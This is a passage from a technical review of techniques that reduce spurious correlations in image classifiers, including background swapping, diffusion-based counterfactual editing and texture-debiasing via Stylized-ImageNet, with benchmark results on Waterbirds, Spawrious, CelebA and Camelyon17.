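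Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 89.6% on Waterbirds images where the bird and background don't match, but fell from 98.4% to 94.8% where they do. The gains on ImageNet-9 were smaller, with accuracy on next-class backgrounds rising from 47.5% to 54.2%. Chang and colleagues used shuffled pixels for the new ImageNet-9 backgrounds because the test images were made by pasting in backgrounds from other photographs, and doing the same in training would have given their method an unfair advantage.

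What replaced the removed bird made a large difference. Training the classifier only on the original and object-removed images gave 85.6% accuracy on the mismatched birds when another network filled the gap with plausible scenery. Filling it with shuffled pixels gave 71.7%, worse than standard training, probably because a scrambled rectangle is itself an easy cue. The classifier can learn that such a rectangle means "no bird" and still use the lake in ordinary pictures.

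### AutoBackSwap step by step

Chang and colleagues needed a box or outline around the object in every image they altered. Roder and Schweighofer reduce this work in their method, AutoBackSwap, and drop the object-removed images:

1. Take a few hundred training images, lay a 16 × 16 grid over each, and mark the cells that contain part of the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
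2. Train a small network, the detector, to predict the marks, and run it on the whole training set.
3. Cut out each object with a strict threshold, so that little background comes with it. Separately, erase the object from its photograph with a looser threshold, so that no part of it stays behind.
4. Fill the hole with AOT-GAN, a ready-made network that paints in missing parts of pictures.
5. During training, pick an object at random, then rotate, resize and shift it. Pick one of the labels at random, take a background from an image with that label, and paste the object onto it.
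6. Train a classifier on these composites in the standard way, using the object's label.

The finished classifier takes ordinary photographs and needs no detector, and the fifth step needs no group labels. In Waterbirds, a background taken from a waterbird image shows water about 95% of the time, and one taken from a landbird image about 5% of the time. Taking the background from either class with equal probability therefore puts water in half of the composites, whichever bird is in front. In Fazla and Hashemi's condition, this makes the majority share α equal to 0.5, so the background no longer has an advantage.

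### Waterbirds without the exceptions

Roder and Schweighofer trained each method on the full Waterbirds training set and again without its 240 minority images. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | With minority images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
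| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Balancing cannot work in the right-hand column, because it only changes how much each image counts. If all landbirds are on land and all waterbirds are on water, a rule based on the background and a rule based on the bird give the same answer for every image, so no choice of weights can favour one over the other. Simplicity bias then leads the network to use the background, which is the easier cue to learn. Last-layer retraining has the same problem, because its "balanced" set contains only two of the four groups. The earlier layers may still encode the bird, but nothing in the data makes the new last layer rely on it over the background.

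AutoBackSwap adds information that the labels lack about which part of the picture is the bird. The method of Chang and colleagues also uses this information, and in this comparison it had exact outlines for every bird, while AutoBackSwap had 287 coarse ones. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the difference without minority images was even larger, at 89.8% to 45.5%. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the methods for that network, so unsuitable settings may explain some of the difference. Their initial tuning also used worst-group accuracy on validation images, so development relied partly on group labels.

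Balancing also prepares a network only for the kinds of background in its groups. In *Causal Feature Alignment*, Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues tested Waterbirds classifiers on new backgrounds such as mountains and dams. The accuracy of last-layer retraining fell from 92% to 84%, while their method stayed at about 93%. It trains a network further so that its features for a whole photograph match its features for the bird alone, using outlines of the bird for about a fifth of the images. The method changes the loss rather than the photographs, but like background swapping, it needs information about where the object is.

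### Dogs and vehicles

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a harder test than Waterbirds, with four dog breeds and six backgrounds. They generated 152,064 pictures with Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images. They then used a captioning model to describe each picture and discarded those whose captions did not mention a dog.

In the one-to-one tasks, most training images of each breed have a background specific to that breed, and a small share have a background that all breeds share. In one task, most labradors are on snow and most dachshunds are in the mountains during training. In the test images, all dachshunds are on snow, and a standard network labelled many of them as labradors.

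In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share two backgrounds in equal numbers, and the other two breeds share two other backgrounds. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A network that used the background to narrow down the breed would always choose from the wrong pair of breeds and score zero. Balancing the combinations of breed and background cannot help, because every combination in the training data is already equally common.

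Roder and Schweighofer report these worst-group accuracies:

| Task | Standard training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
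| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

AutoBackSwap scored highest among these methods on four of the six tasks, but several of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On the easiest task, it did no better than standard training. CLIP, without any training on the dataset, beat all of these methods on three tasks. Group DRO helped on the one-to-one tasks, where the common background partly breaks the correlation, but did slightly worse than standard training on the many-to-many tasks.

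For a second many-to-many test, Roder and Schweighofer generated Spurious Vehicles, 4,096 pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Standard training was 9.5% accurate on the worst group, group DRO 4.8% and last-layer retraining 9.2%. Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5% and AutoBackSwap 87.2%. When given accurate object outlines instead of its own detector's, AutoBackSwap reached 90.1%. A classifier that used only the background would score zero on the worst group, and the standard network came much closer to that than it did on Spawrious. This may be partly because Spurious Vehicles has only 256 pictures per combination, compared with 3,168 in Spawrious.

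Roder and Schweighofer took the dog outlines from SAM 3, a large general-purpose segmentation model. They point out that someone who already has good outlines for the whole dataset has no reason to train a detector. The detector is more useful for industrial or scientific pictures that such models handle badly.

### Which steps matter

The quality of the filling mattered little in AutoBackSwap. On Waterbirds, filling the hole with AOT-GAN gave worst-group accuracy only about two points higher than filling it with shuffled pixels or the picture's average colour. Filling quality mattered more for Chang and colleagues, probably because AutoBackSwap never trains on a background without an object. The pasted bird often covers part of the hole, and any filling still visible appears behind both kinds of bird.

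The masks mattered more. Marking too many cells as bird lowered accuracy only a little, but marking only the cells that the bird filled completely cut off wings, beaks and legs, and accuracy fell sharply. When labelling images, including doubtful cells is therefore safer than leaving them out. Grids of 8 × 8 or coarser also did much worse than 16 × 16, while finer grids did only modestly better.

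Drawing backgrounds uniformly from the full set, without first choosing a label, gave 93.1% with the minority images and 91.7% without them. About three-quarters of the composites then had land backgrounds, so the method evidently doesn't need equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, as long as the background is uncorrelated with the type of bird.

### Why mixup and CutMix are no substitute

Many developers already use generic methods to alter their training images. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image occupies. These methods create unusual combinations, so one might expect them to weaken shortcuts.

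Roder and Schweighofer added both, along with random colour changes, to standard training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed when the training data included the minority images (74.3%), but fell from 33.4% to 15.9% when it did not. It also fell on all six Spawrious tasks, for example from 89.1% to 31.6% on the easiest. They suspect that the changes strengthen reliance on the background, but did not test why. One possible reason is that a CutMix rectangle may contain only water and still count towards the label "waterbird", which teaches the network to associate water with waterbirds.

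The harm did not appear with a vision transformer and the minority images, where the score rose from 63.1% to 66.0%, well within the variation between runs. Chang and colleagues tried mixup alone and found almost no effect on mismatched Waterbirds images (76.7%, compared with 76.1% for standard training).

### Unnatural pictures and artificial tests

Random pasting puts birds in midair and ducks halfway up trees. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that such images could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses. Their classifier's average accuracy on Waterbirds did not fall, but this is weak reassurance because Sagawa and colleagues made the test images in much the same way.

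Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles avoid this overlap because an image generator produced each scene as a whole. Results on these datasets suggest that AutoBackSwap does more than adapt a network to pasted edges. But the images are still artificial, and Bell and colleagues found that the best method on one benchmark can do badly on another.

Results on real photographs are more mixed. Chang and colleagues used the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, holding back some locations for testing. Adding both images with swapped backgrounds and images with the object removed raised the AUC at new locations from 70.2 to 72.3 out of 100, though results varied by one to two points between runs. Penalizing the network's sensitivity to background pixels did equally well (72.2) without new images. New locations also differ in lighting and camera, which background swapping does not address, and the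 animals are often small.

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real photographs, which swapped backgrounds across the whole of ImageNet. Existing models found the objects from their class names and filled the holes left by cutting them out. The researchers chose among up to three outlines for each photograph by checking that classifiers could recognise the class from the cut-out but not from the background. They also varied the object's size and position and blurred its edges slightly.

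Background swapping raised the accuracy of a medium-sized vision transformer on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 69.5% to 75.5% when the other image alterations were basic. When combined with mixup, CutMix and stronger distortions, it made no difference to the small and medium models but raised the largest from 79.3% to 82.4%, though the lower figure varied by 2.3 points between runs. Nauen and colleagues report gains of roughly 2 to 19 points across several architectures on standard tests of distribution shift.

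So a model can train on unnatural composites and still do well on real photographs. Nauen and colleagues avoided the heavy loss on original images that Xiao and colleagues saw, perhaps because they had more data and cleaner cut-outs. But their method changes the object's size and position as well as the background, so the gains do not all come from breaking the link between object and scene.

### When the background is useful evidence

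In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that not every link between an object and its background is spurious. For example, if a bear's distinctive facial markings are partly hidden, its surroundings may help to identify the species. They also argue that suppressing the background improves accuracy in unfamiliar settings but lowers it in familiar ones.

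In the ImageNet-9 experiments, the network trained on original photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. The original background misled it about an object it could otherwise recognise in only 3% of them. If a network will be used on the same mix of scenes it was trained on, making the background uninformative could therefore do more harm than good.

Janouskova and colleagues suggest using both the object and its background as evidence. Their system finds candidate objects, classifies a crop of each, and classifies the whole image separately. It multiplies the classifier's confidence in each crop by a score for how much the crop looks like a complete object, does something similar for the whole image, and gives the answer with the higher product. This takes more computation for every image, and a network can still be confidently wrong about a whole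 image because of its background. But the developer doesn't have to decide how often each object should appear in each setting, as background swapping requires. A developer who swaps backgrounds could pair objects and settings at random, or less evenly if they expect most ducks to be on water.

### Cues on the object itself

Background swapping cannot remove a cue that moves with the object. Lynch and colleagues mention hard discs in ImageNet, which often carry a printed label. Cutting out the disc and pasting it onto a new background would carry the label along with it. A chest drain lies across the lung, so no outline of the lung would reliably exclude it.

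In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues combine parts of different images without needing object outlines. They hide the pixels that a trained network uses least, stopping when its loss starts to rise steeply. They then paste the remaining part over an image from another class and retrain the network's last layer on these composites. The remaining part may be either the object or the shortcut, so they try both assumptions and keep whichever gives the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images.

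On MetaShift's indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, the method scored 78.3% on the worst group, compared with 72.8% for last-layer retraining. On CelebA it scored only 81.9%, compared with 88.3% for last-layer retraining. Much of the face can be separated from the hair, but the researchers note that the colour label also correlates with the amount of hair, which is a property of the hair itself.

Chang and colleagues suggest a way to extend their approach to such cases. If most blue objects belong to one class, a developer could add recoloured copies that keep the class label, and blue images without the object's shape that don't have that label. An outline of the object is no longer enough, because the developer has to know that the cue is colour.

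## Editing images with generative models

A generative model can try to turn a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man, which cutting and pasting cannot do. The goal is a counterfactual image, a copy with only one factor changed. If the core feature is unchanged, the copy keeps the original label and can go into the training set.

Most current methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It produces a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To edit a photograph, people add noise to it, then have the model remove the noise while they steer the result towards a written description or a chosen label. Adding more noise allows a bigger change but preserves less of the original.

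### Editing by written description

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, automated the choice of edits in a method called ALIA:

1. A captioning model describes every training image.
2. A language model condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "in a forest in the dark", without naming the class.
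3. A diffusion model edits the training photographs to match these settings, and each copy keeps its original label.
4. A classifier trained on the original photographs checks the copies. If it confidently gives the original label, the edit probably changed too little. If it is confident of a different label, the edit may have changed the animal itself.
5. A random sample of the remaining copies joins the training set.

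On a seven-class set of camera-trap pictures, ALIA raised accuracy at two new test locations from 67.5% to 84.9%. Adding about 2,200 real photographs from other locations instead raised it to only 74.1%. The comparison favours ALIA, though, because the descriptions that guided its edits came from photographs of the test locations with no animals in them.

ALIA did less well on a small version of Waterbirds in which every training bird was on the matching background. Its average accuracy over the two classes was 71.4%, about seven points higher than with ordinary augmentation. AutoBackSwap, also trained without minority images, reached 92.2% accuracy on its worst group, but it had four times as many training images.

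The fourth step, filtering, could be counterproductive when the shortcut is strong. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently label a waterbird on land as a landbird, so the filter may discard the images that break the correlation. Filtering raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.2% to 71.4%, but this gain is within the variation between runs.

Dunlap and colleagues also had to rerun their experiments after another researcher found a bug in how their code saved models. In the corrected results for CUB, the dataset that supplied the bird photos for Waterbirds, a standard set of random distortions slightly outperformed ALIA. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that ALIA chooses its edits without feedback from the classifier, and reports better results from fewer images when such feedback guides the descriptions.

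### Removing a suspected shortcut

A written description of a setting is too imprecise for removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) instead steer the diffusion model with a classifier that recognises the suspected shortcut. Their method, FastDiME, also computes a mask of the regions the edit has changed most. In the later steps, it restores everything outside the mask to match the original.

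They used the edits to measure reliance on shortcuts. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on three sets of X-rays, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. Then they added a pacemaker to test images without one and removed it from the others. The predicted probability of disease changed by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 respectively. In the last training set, pacemakers were uncorrelated with the disease, so much of the 0.12 may come from side effects of the editing.

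Weng and colleagues suggested adding such images to the training set but did not test the idea. Others have since used FastDiME for this purpose, with mixed results.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Someone has to suspect the pacemaker before anyone can remove it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead uses edits that change the classifier's answer, and asks a teacher whether the answer should have changed. The classifier is called the student, and "distillation" refers to passing on the teacher's knowledge. The current version works like this:

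1. Train the student in the standard way.
2. Edit each training image so that the student gives it a different label.
3. Discard edits that failed to change the student's answer, edits of images that it already misclassified, and edits that look unlike the rest of the dataset.
4. Show the teacher each remaining edit beside its original. The teacher decides whether the core feature has changed.
5. If it has, discard the edit. If it has not, add the edit to the training set with the original label.
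6. Continue training the student on the enlarged set.

Suppose a student learned from CelebA that men are rarely blond. An edit makes a blond woman look male, and the student's prediction changes to "not blond". The hair is still blond, so the teacher rejects the new prediction, and the edited image is added to the training set with the label "blond". If the edit had darkened the hair, the new prediction would be correct, and the teacher would discard the image. CFKD can therefore create images of minority groups, such as blond men, even if the dataset has none.

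Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, compared it with other methods on two small datasets of 1,000 images each. One was CelebA. The other came from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, where the task is to tell whether a small patch contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the hospital can serve as a shortcut. The spurious correlation was 0.96 in both datasets, where 1 would mean no exceptions. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies:

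| Method | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.7% | 55.3% |
| Adding random diffusion variations | 72.7% | 55.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 77.5% | 71.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% | 81.3% |
| CFKD | 79.1% | 78.7% |

RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to a known cue. Like the two balancing methods, it had perfect group labels, which the researchers describe as a disadvantage for CFKD. But CFKD also had an advantage, because its teacher was an "oracle", a classifier trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such a classifier could use it instead of CFKD.

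A human teacher also improved the student on a simpler task, which was to judge the brightness of a small square when the background's brightness was the shortcut. When the teacher answered at random, the student's performance fell to chance, so the benefit depends on the teacher's judgements.

Accuracy also depends on the editing method. On Camelyon17, it was 78.7% with SCE, a slow method, but 50.8% with FastDiME, which is lower than with no correction.

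Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, again found CFKD the most consistently effective method they tested. Both had worked on the earlier paper, so this is not independent confirmation. They also found that developers could not reliably choose settings when the validation set had few minority images. CFKD addresses this problem by selecting the student by the share of its validation edits that the teacher accepts as real changes to the core feature. This requires a good teacher but no minority images.

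### Moving one property at a time

SCE takes most of a minute per image, and it can change several correlated properties at once. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, address both problems with an editor called DiDAE, short for disentangled diffusion autoencoder. It builds on a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP, whose parameters stay fixed. For a face, an edit works as follows:

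1. CLIP turns the photograph into a list of 768 numbers, z.
2. A "dictionary" lists directions in this space, each of which should stand for one property. The photograph's coefficient c says how far it lies along direction v.
3. DiDAE replaces c with c′, the highest or lowest value found among the validation photographs, and leaves the other directions alone:

   z′ = z + (c′ − c) · v

4. A diffusion model trained to draw photographs from CLIP's numbers turns z′ back into a picture. DiDAE first works out the noise from which this model would reproduce the original exactly, and then reuses that noise with z′. The noise carries details such as pose and layout, so these should stay the same.

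DiDAE uses a linear approximation of the student to choose between the highest and lowest value. Suppose the student's score for "blond" is approximately −1.5, and moving one unit along v adds 0.5. If the photograph's coefficient is −1 and the highest is 3, the edit raises the coefficient by 4 and the score by 2. The new score is 0.5, so the predicted answer changes to "blond".

The dictionary can come from annotated attributes, from the directions in which the images vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few directions from a large set. For CelebA, the researchers used the annotations for hair colour and gender, which also define the groups, so that version still needs group labels. For Camelyon17, they used a sparse autoencoder, which needs no hospital labels.

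Because each edit belongs to a known direction, the teacher can judge directions instead of single images. With five directions, two students and 100 edits per direction for each student, a person makes five decisions instead of 1,000. This worked as well as an oracle on the squares but lost about a third of the benefit on CelebA, because the directions there were less separated and each decision accepted or rejected all the edits along a direction.

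### Faces and tissue slides

Bender, Kunz and colleagues measure the benefit as the share of the remaining error that the correction removes:

Gain = 100 × (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before)

where A is the average of the group accuracies on real test images. This is a more lenient measure than worst-group accuracy.

In the CelebA training set, 98% of the images followed the spurious correlation between hair colour and gender. In Camelyon17, the hospital matched the label in every training image, so reweighting could not have helped. For each student, the researchers generated 800 edits for training and 200 for validation, and retrained once, with an oracle as the teacher:

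| Editor | Gain, squares | Gain, CelebA | Gain, Camelyon17 | Edited faces per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 1.5 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 14.3 |

At these speeds, DiDAE edits 1,000 faces in a little over a minute, and SCE takes about 14 hours. DiDAE's lead on CelebA is clear, but the difference on Camelyon17 is less certain because DiDAE's Gain varied by 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run. A Gain of 35 would take a network from, say, 55% to about 71%, which still leaves many errors.

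The researchers also tried removing the gender direction from CLIP's embeddings, with a linear classifier as the student. The Gain was 22.6, compared with 70.6 when they retrained the same kind of student on edited images. They think CLIP encodes gender in several overlapping directions, so the student can still use the others after one is removed.

### Fireboats and lifeboats

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can use DiDAE to search for it. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested this on ImageNet's photographs of fireboats and lifeboats. Fireboats often appear with a jet of water, which earlier research had identified as a shortcut. A classifier trained on the ordinary photographs was already at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to repair, so the researchers strengthened the cue by keeping only fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one. This left 1,406 training images.

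They then searched a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, using a linear approximation of the classifier to choose candidates. DiDAE edited photographs along each candidate direction and counted the edits that both changed the real classifier's answer and moved the image's CLIP embedding in the intended direction.

The water jet direction ranked first. The approximation predicted that editing it would change 444 answers, but only 109 changed, and 92 of those passed both checks. A direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted changes, but only 4 passed. The first author reviewed the edited pairs and marked the jet and two other directions as spurious. After retraining, average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, mostly because accuracy on boats without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%.

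The result shows that the search can recover a known shortcut under favourable conditions. The researchers had selected the training images using the dictionary's own water-jet direction, so the dictionary was certain to contain the cue.

They also tried freight cars and passenger cars without altering the dataset. The search identified railway tracks as a shortcut that nobody had reported for this pair. Retraining raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, but the original classifier had misclassified only two of the 45 test cars with tracks, so there was little room for improvement.

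### When an edit changes the core feature

A generator learns the correlations in its own training data. If nearly all the tumours in that data came from one hospital, editing a healthy tissue patch to match that hospital's staining may also add tumour-like cells. The patch would then enter the new training set labelled "healthy", which would teach the model trained on it to ignore real signs of cancer.

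Weng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to reduce it by training the classifier that steers the edits only on patients with the disease, so that it cannot confuse the pacemaker with the illness. The mask also limits where the picture can change. Some of their edits to faces still altered more than the intended feature.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues measured the problem with separate networks that estimate both properties before and after each edit. Their score is 100 if only one property changed and 0 if both changed equally. DiDAE scored 61.1 on CelebA and 31.5 on Camelyon17. A single edit scoring 61.1 would change the second property about 18% as much as the first, and one scoring 31.5 would change it about 37% as much. Editing staining without affecting the apparent tumour is evidently harder than editing gender without affecting hair. The CelebA score may be inflated, because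 the measuring network learned from the same annotations as the dictionary.

In CFKD the teacher is supposed to catch such failures, but an oracle teacher can be wrong about unusual pictures, and a human teacher without medical training could not judge the tissue. A teacher who approves a whole direction will also approve the occasional bad edits made along it.

Another check is whether a second, separately trained network also changes its answer. If it doesn't, the edit may have exploited a quirk of the student without changing anything a person would notice. On CelebA, 96.5% of SCE's successful edits passed this check, compared with 82.7% of DiDAE's. Yet SCE often added mask-like shapes and odd textures to the faces, which apparently misled both networks. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore give more weight to the Gain on real photographs and also publish a random sample of edits with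 the failures left in.

### When an edit leaves a trace

Even a correct edit can give the classifier a new spurious cue. Many of the camera-trap pictures that Dunlap and colleagues used had a timestamp or watermark, while pictures generated from text usually did not. The researchers cropped the top and bottom of every image so that the classifier could not use this difference.

Other traces are harder to crop out. On CUB, adding pictures generated from text alone reduced accuracy almost immediately, and with 2,000 of them accuracy was lower than with none. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the classifier adapted to the look of the generated pictures. Edited photographs stayed closer to the originals, and adding up to about 1,000 of them, a fifth of the size of the training set, improved accuracy before it began to decline.

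DiDAE's fourth step reduces such traces because reusing the exact noise preserves fine detail, whereas an older method of recovering the noise smooths the picture slightly. In a single run on CelebA, the Gain was 32.7 with the exact noise and 21.3 with the older method. On the squares, however, the older method did better (88.6 compared with 79.2), so smoothing does not always matter.

As with hospital scanners, a trace left by the generator does harm only if it predicts the label. This could happen in CFKD if the teacher accepted many more edits from one class than from the other. A developer can guard against it by adding equal numbers of edited images from each class, or by adding copies of the original photographs that have passed through the generator unedited.

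## Repainting images to weaken texture

Repainting changes the whole surface of an image, whereas counterfactual editing changes one property. It keeps little more than the outlines, so a network can no longer recognise an elephant from a patch of wrinkled grey skin. The skin is part of the animal, unlike a lake behind a bird, so it is debatable whether a correlation with texture is spurious. The case for weakening it is that noise, fog or a change of medium, such as from photograph to pencil drawing, can destroy an object's texture and leave its shape intact.

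### A cat in elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) drew attention to texture with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They found that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks had not been trained on such pictures, which alone could explain the result, so the researchers built images that look more like photographs and contain two contradictory cues.

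Researchers combined 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck, with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, including one of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" and the combined image "Indian elephant". Ten people also saw each cue-conflict image for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

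The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. A model that scores below 50% has a texture bias. People scored 95.9%, ResNet50 22.1%, and three other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

### Stylized-ImageNet

To change this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole of ImageNet:

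1. Take a training photograph and a random painting from a collection of 79,434.
2. Run both through a pretrained network. Each of its filters produces a map of where in the picture a certain pattern occurs.
3. Shift and rescale each of the photograph's maps so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's map. These two numbers describe how strongly a pattern occurs overall but not where, so the layout of the photograph survives.
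4. Turn the altered maps back into a picture, and keep the photograph's label.

Because the painting is chosen at random, its brushwork has no connection with the label. To check that local texture had become uninformative, the researchers used BagNets, versions of ResNet50 that can only combine evidence from small patches. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones. For an unrestricted ResNet50, the figures were 92.9% and 79.0%.

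Training on the repainted images alone raised ResNet50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, which the researchers recovered by mixing the two kinds of image:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 75.1 |

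The accuracy gain in the last row is small, and that network trained for much longer than the ordinary one, so the repainting may not be the cause. The improvement on damaged images is more convincing. On a benchmark with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, snow and JPEG compression, training on both sets lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3 and helped with 13 of the 15. None of these kinds of damage appeared in training. In a separate test, the network trained only on repainted images did worse on blurred images than the ordinary one, perhaps because paintings have many sharp edges.

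Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks rely on texture because they can classify ImageNet images by it, and that relying on shape makes networks more robust. Later researchers have disputed both conclusions.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three objections to how the test works:

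- The texture cue contains more than texture. A "chair" texture transferred onto a boat brings along the colours of the chairs and pieces of their outlines.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. The texture cue therefore fills the whole picture, while the shape cue occupies only part of it, and convolutional networks add up evidence from everywhere.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

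They also argue that a conflict shows which cue is more conspicuous, and that a network can depend on a different cue in ordinary pictures.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scoring is also flawed. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so the score leaves out about three-quarters of the images. People also disagreed a good deal about what the textures were.

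### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by weakening a single cue and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and four alterations:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
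- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table shows accuracy as a share of what each had scored on the unaltered pictures:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
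|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 28% is hard to reconcile with a network that relies mainly on texture, because each piece in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and the texture inside it is untouched. The modern recipe, which uses more varied image alterations and longer training, more than doubled the figure without changing the architecture. CLIP came closest to people overall.

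However, by the researchers' own measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the fine detail in place, so the network that scored 80% still had some texture to use. Shuffling also creates straight seams that don't occur in ordinary photographs, and a standard network may be reacting partly to those. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern changes to training images, such as blanking out parts of them, resemble the shuffling test. Part of the rise from 28% to 62% may therefore come from familiarity with broken-up images.

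The BagNet results are consistent with these findings. They show that small patches contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet, but an ordinary ResNet50 can also use larger structures and evidently does. A network could depend on local shape in everyday photographs and still classify a picture as an elephant when elephant skin covers all of it.

Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They made images that contain either a shape or a texture but not both, and scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label among all its labels. On a scale where 1 means a complete preference for texture, a standard ResNet50 scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The score is near the middle partly because they chose ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture,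 such as strawberries. Their comparison of 32 differently trained ResNet50s may be more informative. The most accurate ones tended to recognise both shapes and textures well.

### Does shape bias make networks robust?

Even if the cue-conflict test is flawed, training on repainted images did make networks more robust. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether shape bias was the reason. They trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, using several kinds of altered image that separate shape from style. One kind was an edge map, a black-and-white drawing of a photograph's outlines. Another was an edge map repainted in the style of a painting, and a third blended the repainted edge map with the original photograph in equal parts.

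One network trained only on photographs. The others trained first on altered images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged pictures. The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on damaged pictures. The shape bias column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Altered images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
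|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues say that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than repainted photographs. This is true of the number of shape answers but not of the ratio. Their main conclusion holds on either measure. Training on edge maps greatly increased the use of shape but did not improve robustness, and the most robust network had the weakest shape bias of the four trained on altered images. Every network trained on repainted images was more robust than the two trained without them.

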